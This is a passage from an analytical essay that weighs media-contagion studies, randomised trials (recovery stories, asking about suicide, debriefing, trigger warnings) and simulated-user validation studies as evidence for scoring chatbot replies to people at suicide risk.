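But the articles weren't independent. Together, the 13 publications ran more than four a day on average, and all articles from the same day are paired with the same count of deaths. If ten newspapers report one celebrity's death and suicides happen to rise that week, the analysis treats this as ten pieces of evidence. The whole period had only about 209 weeks, so the published intervals must be too narrow.

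One association reversed. In 2011 and 2012, the odds of a rise in deaths were about two and a half times as high after articles about one particular method as after other articles (odds ratio 2.47). In 2013 and 2014, the odds ratio was 0.83. A rubric based on the first two years would have penalised these articles heavily, which data from the next two years would not have supported.

### Scoring the story as a whole

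The checklist may have been the problem, because an article can mention a helpline in its last line and still be a story about a death. In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the Toronto articles, grouping them by type of story.

The Werther group contained 2,882 articles that reported a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide together with the method. The Papageno group contained 355 articles with at least one protective element and no suicide or attempt. The remaining 3,130 articles fitted neither group. Over the four weeks after publication, suicides rose or levelled off after Werther articles, declined after Papageno articles and changed little after the rest.

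This is the best evidence in the Toronto data that protective texts protect, and it supports judging a text as a whole. But the test is weaker than it appears, because Hawley and colleagues formed the groups after an earlier analysis of the same articles and deaths had shown that celebrity suicides and methods in headlines came before rises in suicides. They describe the groups as rough stand-ins for narratives that coders would ideally have defined in advance. They also again treated articles as independent events. The Werther effect was unexpectedly strongest in the fourth week, which they say may be due to chance.

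Articles in the Papageno group differ from those in the Werther group by offering something hopeful and by not reporting a death, and either difference could explain the decline. To find out which, researchers would need to compare hopeful articles with neutral ones that also leave out suicidal behaviour, such as reports on research funding.

The clearest single case of protection is a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic about someone who survives a suicidal crisis, with a helpline's phone number as its title. SPRC's *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides* reports that in the 34 days when the song had most public attention, calls to the helpline were 6.9 per cent above the expected number and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected. Experts would have labelled the song protective, and the lower-than-expected number of suicides is consistent with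 that label. But one very popular song can't show how well the label works in general.

### Better reporting and the number of deaths

If the guidelines correctly identify what does the harm, deaths should fall when journalists follow them. Researchers could test this in Canada after a campaign that began in November 2015, in which suicide-prevention experts held forums with journalists, spoke at their conferences and helped to write new guidelines. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2024) compared articles from the six years before the campaign with articles from the three years after its main phase.

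The reporting followed the guidelines much more closely. The share of articles that mentioned the method fell from 53 to 18 per cent, while the share that listed community resources rose from 1 to 28 per cent and the share that listed warning signs rose from 1 to 35 per cent. The reporting got worse on one item, as the share of articles with simplistic explanations rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

Suicides in the Greater Toronto Area averaged 70.1 a month before the final period and 62.2 during it. Using a time-series model, the researchers estimated a fall of 5.4 deaths a month, which was not statistically significant (95 per cent interval from about 12 fewer to 1 more, p = 0.12). The final period also included much of the Covid-19 pandemic, so changes other than those in newspaper coverage may have affected the number of suicides.

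The study could hardly have found a realistic effect. Suppose that heavy coverage of a celebrity's death raises suicides by 13 per cent for four weeks, and that this happens twice a year. Perfect reporting that removed the whole effect would then prevent

(8 / 52) × 13% ≈ 2% of suicides,

or about 1.4 deaths a month in the Toronto area. The model's standard error was 3.4 deaths a month, so a reliable test needed an effect of nearly 10.

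Sinyor and colleagues suggest a different reason for the disappointing result, which is that reporters had changed the details but not the kind of story they told. In 2020 and 2021, 55 per cent of articles still told of a death or an attempt, and fewer than 4 per cent were about survival. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the work on narratives, but the researchers proposed it after deaths had failed to fall clearly, so it needs its own test. Without one, any result could be explained by a feature that the checklist left out, and no result could count against the experts who wrote the checklist.

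An earlier evaluation, *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario*, found a similar result. After the release of national guidelines, ten harmful elements became less common and messages of hope became four times as common, but the number of suicides did not change. Sinyor and colleagues cite more favourable results from Austria and Germany, where reporting improved and suicides fell after efforts to educate journalists.

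*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. Fourteen measured whether reporting followed the guidelines, and only three counted suicides, too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. Media researchers, like the designers of chatbot tests, usually measure compliance with a rubric. For example, *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2025) compared Canadian and Israeli newspapers only on compliance.

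Scotti Requena and colleagues still support the guidelines because following them is unlikely to do harm and may do some good. That is a fair reason to keep a precaution that takes little effort, but it doesn't show that articles meeting more of the guidelines are safer than those meeting fewer.

### Tweets that a model classified

Human coders can read only a few thousand articles. In *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter* (2022), Metzler, Baginski and colleagues trained language models on 3,202 hand-labelled tweets so that the models could classify millions. The main categories were reports of suicides, personal stories of coping, suicidal thoughts without any sign of coping, messages about prevention, messages that only raised awareness of suicide, and irrelevant tweets.

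This is very similar to using a judge model, and it worked about as well. On the five relevant categories, two trained people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.85, and the model agreed with each of them at about 0.80. That is excellent reliability by the standards of most studies of chatbot replies.

In *Association of 7 million+ tweets featuring suicide-related content with daily calls*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues then used the model to classify 7.15 million American tweets from 2016 to 2018. They tested whether each category's share of a day's tweets was related to that day's suicides and calls to the national helpline. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, which the Toronto researchers could not do for their regrouped articles.

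| Category of tweet | Helpline calls when its share was higher | Suicides when its share was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | More | Fewer |
| Coping | More | No clear difference |
| Suicidal thoughts without coping | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Awareness only | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Reports of suicides | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The researchers had expected fewer deaths on days with more prevention and coping tweets, and more deaths on days with more reports of suicides. Only the hypothesis about prevention held. Days when the share of prevention tweets was ten percentage points higher had about one fewer suicide, in a country with roughly 129 a day. The p-value was 0.038, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five categories.

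Suicides were slightly more common on days when the total number of tweets about suicide was higher, the reverse of the result for newspaper articles in Toronto. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think this total may reflect the public reaction to a celebrity's death better than the share of tweets that report suicides.

The failure of the harmful label is informative because poor agreement can't easily explain it. People and the model could recognise a report of a suicide, and decades of research supported the label, but it didn't identify the days with more deaths. Most tweets reporting a suicide are probably about people few readers have heard of. The null result for coping tweets is less informative, since they made up under 1 per cent of the total.

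Helpline calls are a doubtful substitute for deaths. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues treat an increase in calls as a good sign because it shows more people seeking help, while *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* uses calls to the same helpline to estimate suicidal ideation, which makes an increase a bad sign. Both interpretations are reasonable. After Logic's song, calls rose and suicides fell, but after celebrity suicides both tend to rise. A chatbot company that counted how many users contacted a crisis line would also have difficulty telling whether an increase was good or bad.

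### The dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

In 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl who kills herself and leaves recordings explaining why. Before anyone had figures for deaths, specialists in suicide prevention warned that it could endanger vulnerable teenagers, so their warning was a forecast about a particular work.

Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues found that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was about 29 per cent higher than expected in April 2017, the month after the release of the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. The rise was significant among boys but not among girls. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that viewers imitate someone they identify with, because the character who dies is a girl. Hawley and colleagues cite another study that linked the series to suicides in its young target audience.

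Daniel Romer then reanalysed the data Bridge and colleagues had used. Suicide among teenage boys had been rising for years, and each month's figure is correlated with the next. When Romer allowed for both, the increase among boys in April was no greater than the increase in March, which came before the series was available.

Romer's reanalysis removes much of the support for the warning but doesn't refute it. A series could harm some viewers and help others, or harm too few to show up in a national monthly total. Evidence of imitation is also weaker for fiction than for news. According to Domaradzki, studies of real suicides were about four times as likely to find imitation as studies of fictional ones. The specialists may have been right to urge caution, but the April figures don't prove that they foresaw the result.

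### Readers, populations and private conversations

None of the studies that count deaths shows that the people who died had read the articles or seen the tweets. A few other studies have better evidence of exposure. In the week after an episode of the British hospital drama *Casualty* showed a character harming himself, self-harm of the same kind rose by 17 per cent. Domaradzki reports that 20 per cent of patients said the programme had influenced their decision. *Mental Health Coping Stories on Social Media* (2023) followed Twitter users who had replied to stories about coping with suicidal thoughts, and compared their posts before and after. Replying shows that they saw the story, but the study measured how people write, and those who chose to reply may already have been recovering. Randomised trials of recovery stories avoid this self-selection by assigning people what to read, though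 they measure suicidal ideation rather than deaths.

Population studies can detect effects that nobody could predict for a single reader. If coverage of Williams's death caused all 1,841 excess suicides, that was about one death for every 170,000 Americans. An expert who predicted that a particular article would not lead a particular reader to suicide would still almost always have been right. A harm score from 1 to 7 for one described user is too coarse to show a risk this small, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would need to know about it.

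The findings only partly apply to chatbots. Coverage of a celebrity's death reaches millions of people at once, continues for weeks and gives them a real person to identify with. A chatbot reply has one reader, responds to what she has just written and usually isn't about anyone's death. The harmful labels that the Toronto data supported would apply to a chatbot that told a user suicide was inevitable. They don't apply to the CV reply, whose supposed fault is leaving out a question and a phone number.

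There is a little evidence on the effect of giving the phone number. The Toronto newspapers ran 123 articles that listed community resources. Fewer deaths followed 50 per cent of them and more deaths followed 39 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. About a quarter of the prevention tweets gave the helpline's number, but Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues could not tell whether the number or the rest of the message accounted for the extra calls.

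## Randomised trials that gave vulnerable people a text, a question or a treatment

A randomised trial can show how the people who read a text felt a week later, which the newspaper studies could not. Several groups have run such trials with people at risk of suicide, mostly to test whether stories of recovery have a protective effect, known as the Papageno effect.

### Recovery stories for psychiatric patients

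Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, recruited 172 patients at two Vienna hospitals, 97 per cent of them inpatients. Ninety-two patients read a two-page interview with someone who had prepared for a suicide attempt, rang a crisis line just beforehand and got through the crisis with a counsellor's help. The other 80 read about a campaign to rebuild a lakeside railway. The patients answered questionnaires before reading, straight afterwards and a week later, and 153 completed the study.

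The researchers expected the recovery story to reduce suicidal ideation, and it did in the 99 patients with affective disorders, such as depression. A week later, their ideation was 0.15 standard deviations lower than in comparable patients who had read about the railway. In the 73 patients with other diagnoses, ideation was 0.19 standard deviations higher straight after reading. The abstract gives an interval for this increase that excludes zero, while the discussion describes the increase as just short of significant. But the difference between the two diagnostic groups was significant at both times.

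A rater told only that someone was a "psychiatric inpatient" would have had to give the story one score for both groups. Adding the diagnosis would help only if the rater knew how it would affect the reaction, and even the researchers had no firm prediction. The "other diagnoses" group was also mixed, and most categories in it had too few patients to show who had reacted badly.

Readers of the recovery story felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, but this passed within a week. A developer who asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of the article might have dropped a text that later helped depressed patients.

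*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial with 299 people aged 14 to 19. Half watched a video of under five minutes in which a 17-year-old boy describes his suicidal crisis and how he got help from a teacher, friends and professionals. The rest watched the same boy talk about food and fitness. Immediately afterwards, suicidal ideation was 0.09 points lower on a six-point scale in the first group, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

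Four weeks later the difference was still 0.09 points, but its interval had widened to −0.19 to 0.00. The trial therefore can't show whether this effect lasted, although Braun and colleagues say it was not maintained. The intention to seek professional help was still higher at four weeks. Mood dipped at first, as it had in the psychiatric patients.

An international jury of suicide-prevention specialists picked the video used in this trial from seven that school students had made. The result is mildly reassuring about the jury's choice, but nobody tested the other six videos, so it doesn't show that the jury could tell a better video from a worse one.

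### Do more vulnerable people benefit more?

Braun and colleagues expected a larger effect in adolescents who felt more hopeless, but did not find one. However, their trial was too small to detect effects below medium size, and a difference between subgroups is harder to detect than an overall effect.

For *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) obtained the individual records of 2,350 participants from eight earlier trials. In the six trials of personal recovery stories, suicidal ideation among vulnerable participants was 0.22 standard deviations lower after the story than after the control material (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.39). At that effect size, a vulnerable person who got the story would have lower ideation than one who got the control material about 56 per cent of the time. Among all participants in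 the same six trials, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations and not significant.

These figures suggest that the less vulnerable half gained nothing, or did slightly worse. But the review reports no test of the difference between the two halves, and there are other reasons for caution:

- "Vulnerable" often meant only that someone scored above the middle of the sample on a questionnaire about suicidal ideation, in trials with members of the general public.
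- The researchers had planned to compare people by vulnerability. After registering the study, they changed the main analysis to cover vulnerable people only.
- Members of the review team had run all eight trials.
- Most of the trials inferred ideation from how strongly people endorsed reasons for living or beliefs about coping. Only one of the six used a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts themselves. It followed up men four weeks after a documentary, and among the vulnerable ones the difference was 0.02.

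The last point could reflect the longer wait rather than the questionnaire. Even a direct measure of ideation is a surrogate for suicide attempts, and a treatment can affect the two differently. In *Comparative Effectiveness of Individual, Group, Family and Combined Therapy Formats on Suicidality*, individual therapy reduced both ideation and attempts. Group therapy reduced ideation by about as much but had no clear effect on attempts, although the interval for attempts ran from a 60 per cent fall to more than a doubling.

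The evidence favours recovery stories for some people at risk, with small effects over a few weeks. It doesn't support a general rule that vulnerability makes a text more helpful or more harmful. Among the psychiatric patients, the kind of illness mattered, which a rater can't learn from a scale of low to high vulnerability.

### Safeguards

Ethics committees approved these trials partly because of who took part. The researchers in the Vienna hospitals excluded patients who were at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, or whose doctors judged them too ill. Both articles advertised the crisis line, so the control group got some help too, and the researchers explained the study to all participants at the end.

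In the trial with adolescents, a researcher checked the immediate suicide risk of the 53 participants, out of 299, who scored high on hopelessness and told them where to find help. None of them had to leave the trial. Participants under 18 needed parental consent.

Researchers have recruited people at higher risk online. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, describes an online trial that randomly assigned 266 adults with recent suicidal ideation or attempts to one of three articles. In an American pilot study, *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) showed filmed interviews to young adults who had wished they were dead in the past month. The lead researcher went through the consent form with each participant on a video call, and participants received crisis numbers both at recruitment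 and in the survey. The pilot had 16 responses and no control group, so it provides little evidence about effects. One participant said that at their lowest they wouldn't sit through a 33-minute interview, a problem that a rater might miss.

The choice of texts also protected participants. The researchers compared a story they hoped would help with one about a railway or a healthy diet, so they gave nobody a text they believed to be dangerous. The same design would suit two chatbot replies that competent clinicians disagree about, which might be true of the CV reply and the check-in reply.

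The safeguards limit what researchers can learn from these trials. Excluding patients in immediate danger leaves their reactions untested, and researchers can't measure the effect of providing a crisis number if every participant gets one.

### Asking about suicide

Many doctors used to fear that a direct question about suicide, like the one in the check-in reply, could plant the idea. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey of 170 German family doctors in which 23 per cent would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients for this reason. In an English survey, between a quarter and a third of family doctors (two papers report different figures) thought that asking could cause thoughts of self-harm. These doctors, who saw depressed patients every week, were in effect scoring a single question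 for harm.

Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, tested whether asking about suicide prompts suicidal thoughts or distress in 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned whole classes to a survey with or without questions about suicide, and two days later asked everyone about suicidal ideation. Of the students who had been asked before, 4.7 per cent reported it, compared with 3.9 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Distress was about the same in both groups.

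According to PsychiatryOnline, 18.9 per cent of the depressed students who had seen the questions reported suicidal ideation, against 23.8 per cent of those who hadn't. These students were already at risk, so they should have done worst if the questions were dangerous. Gould suggested that being asked may have been a relief.

In *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, Crawford, Thana and colleagues (2011) telephoned 443 adult patients of four London practices who had signs of depression. They asked some about suicidal thoughts and the rest about diet and lifestyle. Ten to fourteen days later, 28.0 per cent of those asked about suicidal thoughts and 24.1 per cent of the others felt that life was not worth living (odds ratio 1.23, interval 0.76 to 1.98). If someone reported suicidal thoughts, the researcher assessed the risk further, told them about sources of help and, if they had a plan,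 asked for permission to contact their doctor.

The unadjusted figure is a better guide to the whole group than the adjusted odds ratio of 0.88 given in the abstract. The adjusted ratio looks more reassuring, but it comes from a model in which the effect of the questions varies with employment, so strictly it applies to patients who were unemployed.

A second problem is that follow-up data were missing for more of the patients who had been asked about suicide. This matters for chatbots because the worry about the check-in reply is that the woman will close the window. The paper contradicts itself about which group was which size, so the losses could have been either 29 per cent of those asked about suicide and 12 per cent of the others, which would be a worrying gap, or 23 and 19 per cent, which would be an ordinary one.

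Reviews of the wider literature have not found the feared harm from asking people about suicide. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 papers, none of which found a significant increase in suicidal ideation. DeCou and Schumann (2017) pooled the results of 13 articles in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* and also found no significant harm. A later meta-analysis, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, covered 20 samples with 13,192 people. According to The Mental Elf, it found that taking part in such research was often beneficial.

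Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, but their evidence for this is weaker. Several of the studies tested telephone support or counselling rather than a question, and others followed people in treatment, many of whom would have improved anyway. Dazzi and colleagues also report that Gould's students were less distressed after the questions, but this was true only of the depressed students.

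### How small an effect the trials could detect

Gould's trial found no significant increase in suicidal ideation, but it could have missed a fairly large one. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.72 to 2.00. If the true rate without the questions was 3.9 per cent, the rate with them could be anything from 2.8 to 7.5 per cent. The trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise only if the rate reached about 6.5 per cent, or higher after allowing for similarities between students in the same class. If the observed gap of 0.8 percentage points were real, it would mean 8,000 more students with suicidal ideation in every million, and a trial would need about 10,000 students in each group to detect it.

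Crawford and colleagues planned their trial to detect a rise from 30 to 45 per cent in the proportion of patients who felt that life was not worth living. They say that a trial of self-harm would have needed over a million people, because only about 3 in 1,000 harm themselves in a two-week period. A trial of that size could detect a relative rise of about 10 per cent. Detecting a doubling would take about 7,800 people in each group, which is large but feasible for a company with millions of users.

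The trials therefore rule out the fear that asking about suicide commonly plants the idea, but not a small average increase in suicidal thoughts, or harm to a few people that is offset by benefits to others. In a trial with 259 people, Harris and Goh's *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?* found no average effect of suicide questions, yet 24 per cent of participants reacted negatively and 20 per cent positively. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and earlier suicide attempts, in which suicidality rose during 16.4 per cent of assessment sessions and fell during 17.5 per cent. Some of these changes must be ordinary ups and downs, but we can't tell how many without knowing how each person would have felt if they hadn't been asked.

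*Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter replying to Dazzi and colleagues, objects that a participant could always die by suicide after a study that asks about it, and that the influence of the questions is impossible to measure. This is right for any one participant, but a large enough randomised trial can measure the average influence.

It is less clear how far the results apply to the check-in reply. The students and patients had agreed to answer questions about their health, and in London a researcher was on the line to help, whereas the woman had asked about a CV. The trials suggest that the question is unlikely to make her suicidal, but they don't show whether she would answer it.

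### Debriefing and trigger warnings

In the 1980s and 1990s, many employers and emergency services offered psychological debriefing after accidents and disasters. In a single-session debriefing, a counsellor meets a survivor within days or weeks, goes through what happened and how it felt, explains that strong reactions are normal and gives advice on coping. This seemed kind and sensible, and many parts of it would score well on a rubric for chatbot replies.

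Trials did not support this. In 1997 Jonathan Bisson and colleagues reported a trial of 133 people in hospital with burns. Thirteen months later, 26 per cent of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 9 per cent of the others. By chance, the debriefed patients had worse burns and more distress to begin with, so the session may not have caused the whole gap. In a trial of people injured in road accidents, Richard Mayou and colleagues found that the debriefed group was worse off three years later. People with severe early symptoms mostly recovered without debriefing but stayed unwell if they had received it.

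A Cochrane review of 15 trials, by Suzanna Rose and colleagues (2002), found no evidence that a single debriefing session prevented PTSD, and recommended an end to compulsory debriefing. On average, the sessions showed no benefit and no clear harm. Retelling the event in detail soon afterwards may strengthen some people's memories of it, but the trials did not test this.

People who received debriefing often liked it. In an Australian trial, Rhonda Small and colleagues (2000) offered debriefing by a midwife to women who had had a caesarean or another operative birth, and 94 per cent of those who received it called it helpful or very helpful. Six months later, 17 per cent of the debriefing group and 14 per cent of the control group were depressed. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial showed no sign of the benefit the women had reported.

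An immediate reaction can also suggest more harm than there was, as it did with the recovery stories that lowered readers' mood. In one of the interview studies that Dazzi and colleagues reviewed, 22 per cent of people with a history of self-harm or suicidality felt worse by the end, but participants saw the research as worthwhile whether or not their mood had improved. A chatbot user's immediate reaction could therefore make a response seem less harmful than it is, or more.

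Trigger warnings are notices that a text or video may upset people, particularly those who have been through something similar. In 2020 Payton Jones and colleagues gave 451 trauma survivors disturbing passages from literature, with or without a warning. The warnings did not reduce distress, even when the passage matched the reader's own trauma. They also led survivors to see their trauma as more central to who they were. Victoria Bridgland and colleagues (2023) pooled 12 studies and found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand but did not make the material less upsetting.

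The harm is small, mostly some extra anxiety for a minute or two. Supporters of warnings can also reply that a warning is meant to give people a choice, which is worth something even if most of them read on. The experiments are stronger evidence against the claim that warnings make the material less upsetting than against this argument about choice.

Suicide prevention has had failures too. Wellbery notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that some school programmes have shown no benefit and may have caused harm. In their meta-analysis, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues mention well-meant media messages that were followed by more suicides, typically because they featured a particular death or method.

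### What an annotator would have scored

Nobody asked annotators to score these measures before the trials, so the middle column of this table is a guess:

| Measure | Likely score from common clinical intuition | Result in trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery story for psychiatric patients | Safe and hopeful, with some concern about the description of the crisis | Slightly less ideation with affective disorders, slightly more with other diagnoses |
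| Direct question about suicide | Risky to many doctors 20 years ago, good practice to most now | No detectable increase in ideation |
| Single session of debriefing | Supportive | No benefit on average, worse outcomes in some trials |
| Trigger warning | Considerate | More anxiety beforehand, no less distress afterwards |

The score an annotator gives a chatbot for asking directly about suicide depends on when the annotator trained. Current rubrics reward the question, and the trial evidence supports this. Clinicians' intuition about it has probably improved because researchers tested it. An annotator who has learned the trial results can make good forecasts about what the trials covered, but there is less reason to trust the same annotator on a question that no one has tested, such as whether a chatbot should help with the CV first.

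Debriefing is the most troubling case for harm scores, because nearly every check other than a trial would have missed the mistake. Clinicians would have agreed with each other, a judge model's ratings would have matched theirs, and most recipients would have said that debriefing helped.

### Why these cases can't give an error rate

The trials of debriefing and trigger warnings are famous because their results surprised people. Few people outside the field hear about a trial that confirms a sensible measure works. The table therefore doesn't show that clinical intuition is wrong half the time.

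Suppose experts expect 1,000 measures to help and are right about 900 of them. If 10 of the 100 failures become well known, but only one of the 900 successes does, someone who knew only those 11 cases would think experts are wrong 91 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

A fairer sample would include every trial in a field, whatever its result. *Efficacy of interventions for suicide and self-injury in children and adolescents* comes closer to this. It pooled trials of treatments for young people and found no significant effect on suicidal ideation, attempts or deaths. Presumably somebody expected each treatment to work, so hopes in this area seem to have been too high. Reviews of other treatments are more favourable. In the comparison of therapy formats, individual therapy reduced suicide attempts by about 25 per cent, and *Effectiveness of distance-based suicide interventions*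 found that remote help slightly reduced ideation and suicidal behaviour on average.

Even a complete set of trials would not give the error rate for everyday clinical judgment, because researchers tend to run trials where there is real doubt. They do not randomise patients to test obviously harmful responses, such as telling them to kill themselves. Outcomes are also often missing. SPRC's *Assessment of Suicidality in Depression Research* (2024) describes a meta-analysis that found that trials of psychological treatments for depression rarely report suicidal thoughts or behaviour, although they enrol many of the people most likely to have them.

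## Comparisons of simulated users with real ones

Trials with people at risk are slow and need safeguards, so designers of chatbot tests often have an AI model play the vulnerable user. A simulated version of the woman who lost her job could resemble her in three ways. Its messages could look like hers. It could behave as she would over a whole conversation, for example by leaving when a reply annoys her. Or its state afterwards, such as its level of distress on Monday, could match hers.

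Simulated users can predict harm only if their outcomes match those of real users, or at least if the differences in outcome between replies match. An error of the same size after the CV reply and the check-in reply would cancel out when the two are compared.

### Clinicians' ratings of realism

Designers of simulated users mostly check whether the messages look real. For *SAFE-Teen*, four clinicians judged how much two candidate models sounded like teenagers in ten conversations, without knowing which model was which. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees each invented a patient and interviewed four simulated versions of that patient for 15 minutes each. The best simulator scored 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity.

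These ratings can expose obvious faults. The clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* found the simulated users mostly realistic but noticed that they repeated themselves. However, clinicians can only compare simulated patients with the patients they remember. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same suicide-risk test, warns that there is no settled standard of realism. Clinicians may know therapy transcripts best, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots than with therapists.

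A clinician also can't see what the real person would have done at the same point. The simulated woman may answer the question about suicide believably when the real one would have closed the chat. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed simulated patients, and their first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 of 30 cases, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish equivalence to real patients.

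*TherapyGym* (2026) used a different check, in which an annotator correctly matched each of 40 simulated conversations to one of ten patient profiles. This shows that the model kept to its profiles. Real people may be harder to match, because they leave out things that embarrass them or seem unimportant to them.

Simulated users can match the style of real users' messages and still behave differently over a conversation. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), models simulated people consulting an AI assistant while playing the board game Othello. Giving the models examples of real messages raised the similarity in style to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But the simulated players gave board coordinates more often than people did, and their conversations took a different course. The researchers returned to real participants' messages for their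 main causal test.

### Checks against real patients

Simulated patients can each be convincing and still be unrealistic as a group. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in a depression questionnaire 28,800 times as people from 120 demographic groups. Of the cases with raised scores, 97.3 per cent satisfied a basic diagnostic rule for depression. But for every group that Keough could compare with American survey data, the average score was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a scale from 0 to 24. Scores were too high both when the person was described in a clinical intake form, which a model may reasonably take as a sign that the person is unwell, and when the description was in the first person.

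*The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real people who had the same total score, so differences in severity can't explain its results. One of its questionnaires, the PHQ-9, asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression. Real people reach the same total in different ways, for example through poor sleep and loss of interest or through worthlessness and poor concentration. The simulated patients had a bit of everything. For total scores of 15 to 24 out of 27:

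| | Real respondents | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of "not at all" | 10–15% | 0–4.5% |
| Questionnaires that report all of the first eight symptoms | 47–62% | 99–100% |

On the questionnaires where the researchers could measure variety, real people's answers were 1.5 to 11 times as varied as those of simulated users with the same total score. In one study of symptoms after an injury, even students told to feign for money answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total, while the best model did so only 37% as often. Only 39 students were feigning, but the gap is large.

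The paper's explanation is that a model answers each question at the level typical of the condition and severity in its instructions. This may even help the model impress clinicians, because a patient with every textbook symptom is easy to recognise.

The lack of variety matters when simulated patients are used to test another AI system. In simulated interviews, patients given only a severity level seemed to have nearly every symptom, so an AI interviewer that reported every symptom as present would have looked as good as one that used the patient's answers. When the simulated patients were given real people's symptom profiles, the actual interviewer was right about 96 to 98 per cent of symptoms, while reporting every symptom as present would have been right about 81 per cent. Real profiles restored half to two-thirds of the missing variety. Without them, a safety test with hundreds of simulated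 users may include far fewer kinds of people than it appears to.

Comparisons with real therapy transcripts are less conclusive. *Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the emotional language of 76 therapy sessions from public video sites with that of AI-generated sessions. The real sessions varied much more in arousal, meaning how calm or agitated the language was. The paper concludes that the generated sessions fall short especially in the client's role, but its evidence is weaker for clients than for counsellors. Clients' variability in arousal differed significantly from that in the real sessions in only six of ten generated samples. People whose therapy appears on these sites may also be unusual clients.

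### Customer-service tests with real people

Two 2026 studies put real people into τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles bookings, orders and returns for a customer usually played by another model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

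The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was, probably because they were easy to deal with. They gave all the details at once and seldom expressed anger. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49 per cent were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent of people's messages. GPT-5.1, the model that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely as a rater, also rated the quality of conversations more favourably than people did.

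Zhou and colleagues told a simulator, GPT-5-mini, about these faults and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviors became more humanlike, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers could be too low or too high. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of Americans on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation.

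Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 15 per cent fails five times in a row 44 per cent of the time, and would look easier on a retest. The differences between groups are harder to explain this way, since every group drew on the same 18 tasks. The table shows results for participants aged 18 to 34. The last column gives the average gap between success rates with people and in simulation, across six levels of difficulty.

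| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| American, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| American, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| Indian | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenyan | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigerian | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians. By design, the simulated success rate averaged 50 per cent over the six levels. A designer who compared only that average with the agent's success rate among speakers of Standard American English would have found almost no error, but would have overestimated its success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by nine percentage points.

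Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations. If they do, a simulated user who volunteers every relevant fact will make a chatbot look safer than it is. Some evidence from counselling suggests that simulated users are too forthcoming. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and more neatly than human role-players, which changed how the counsellors responded. But tests such as SIM-VAIL instruct the simulated user to provoke failures, which biases the results in the opposite direction.

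### Reactions to agreement and disagreement

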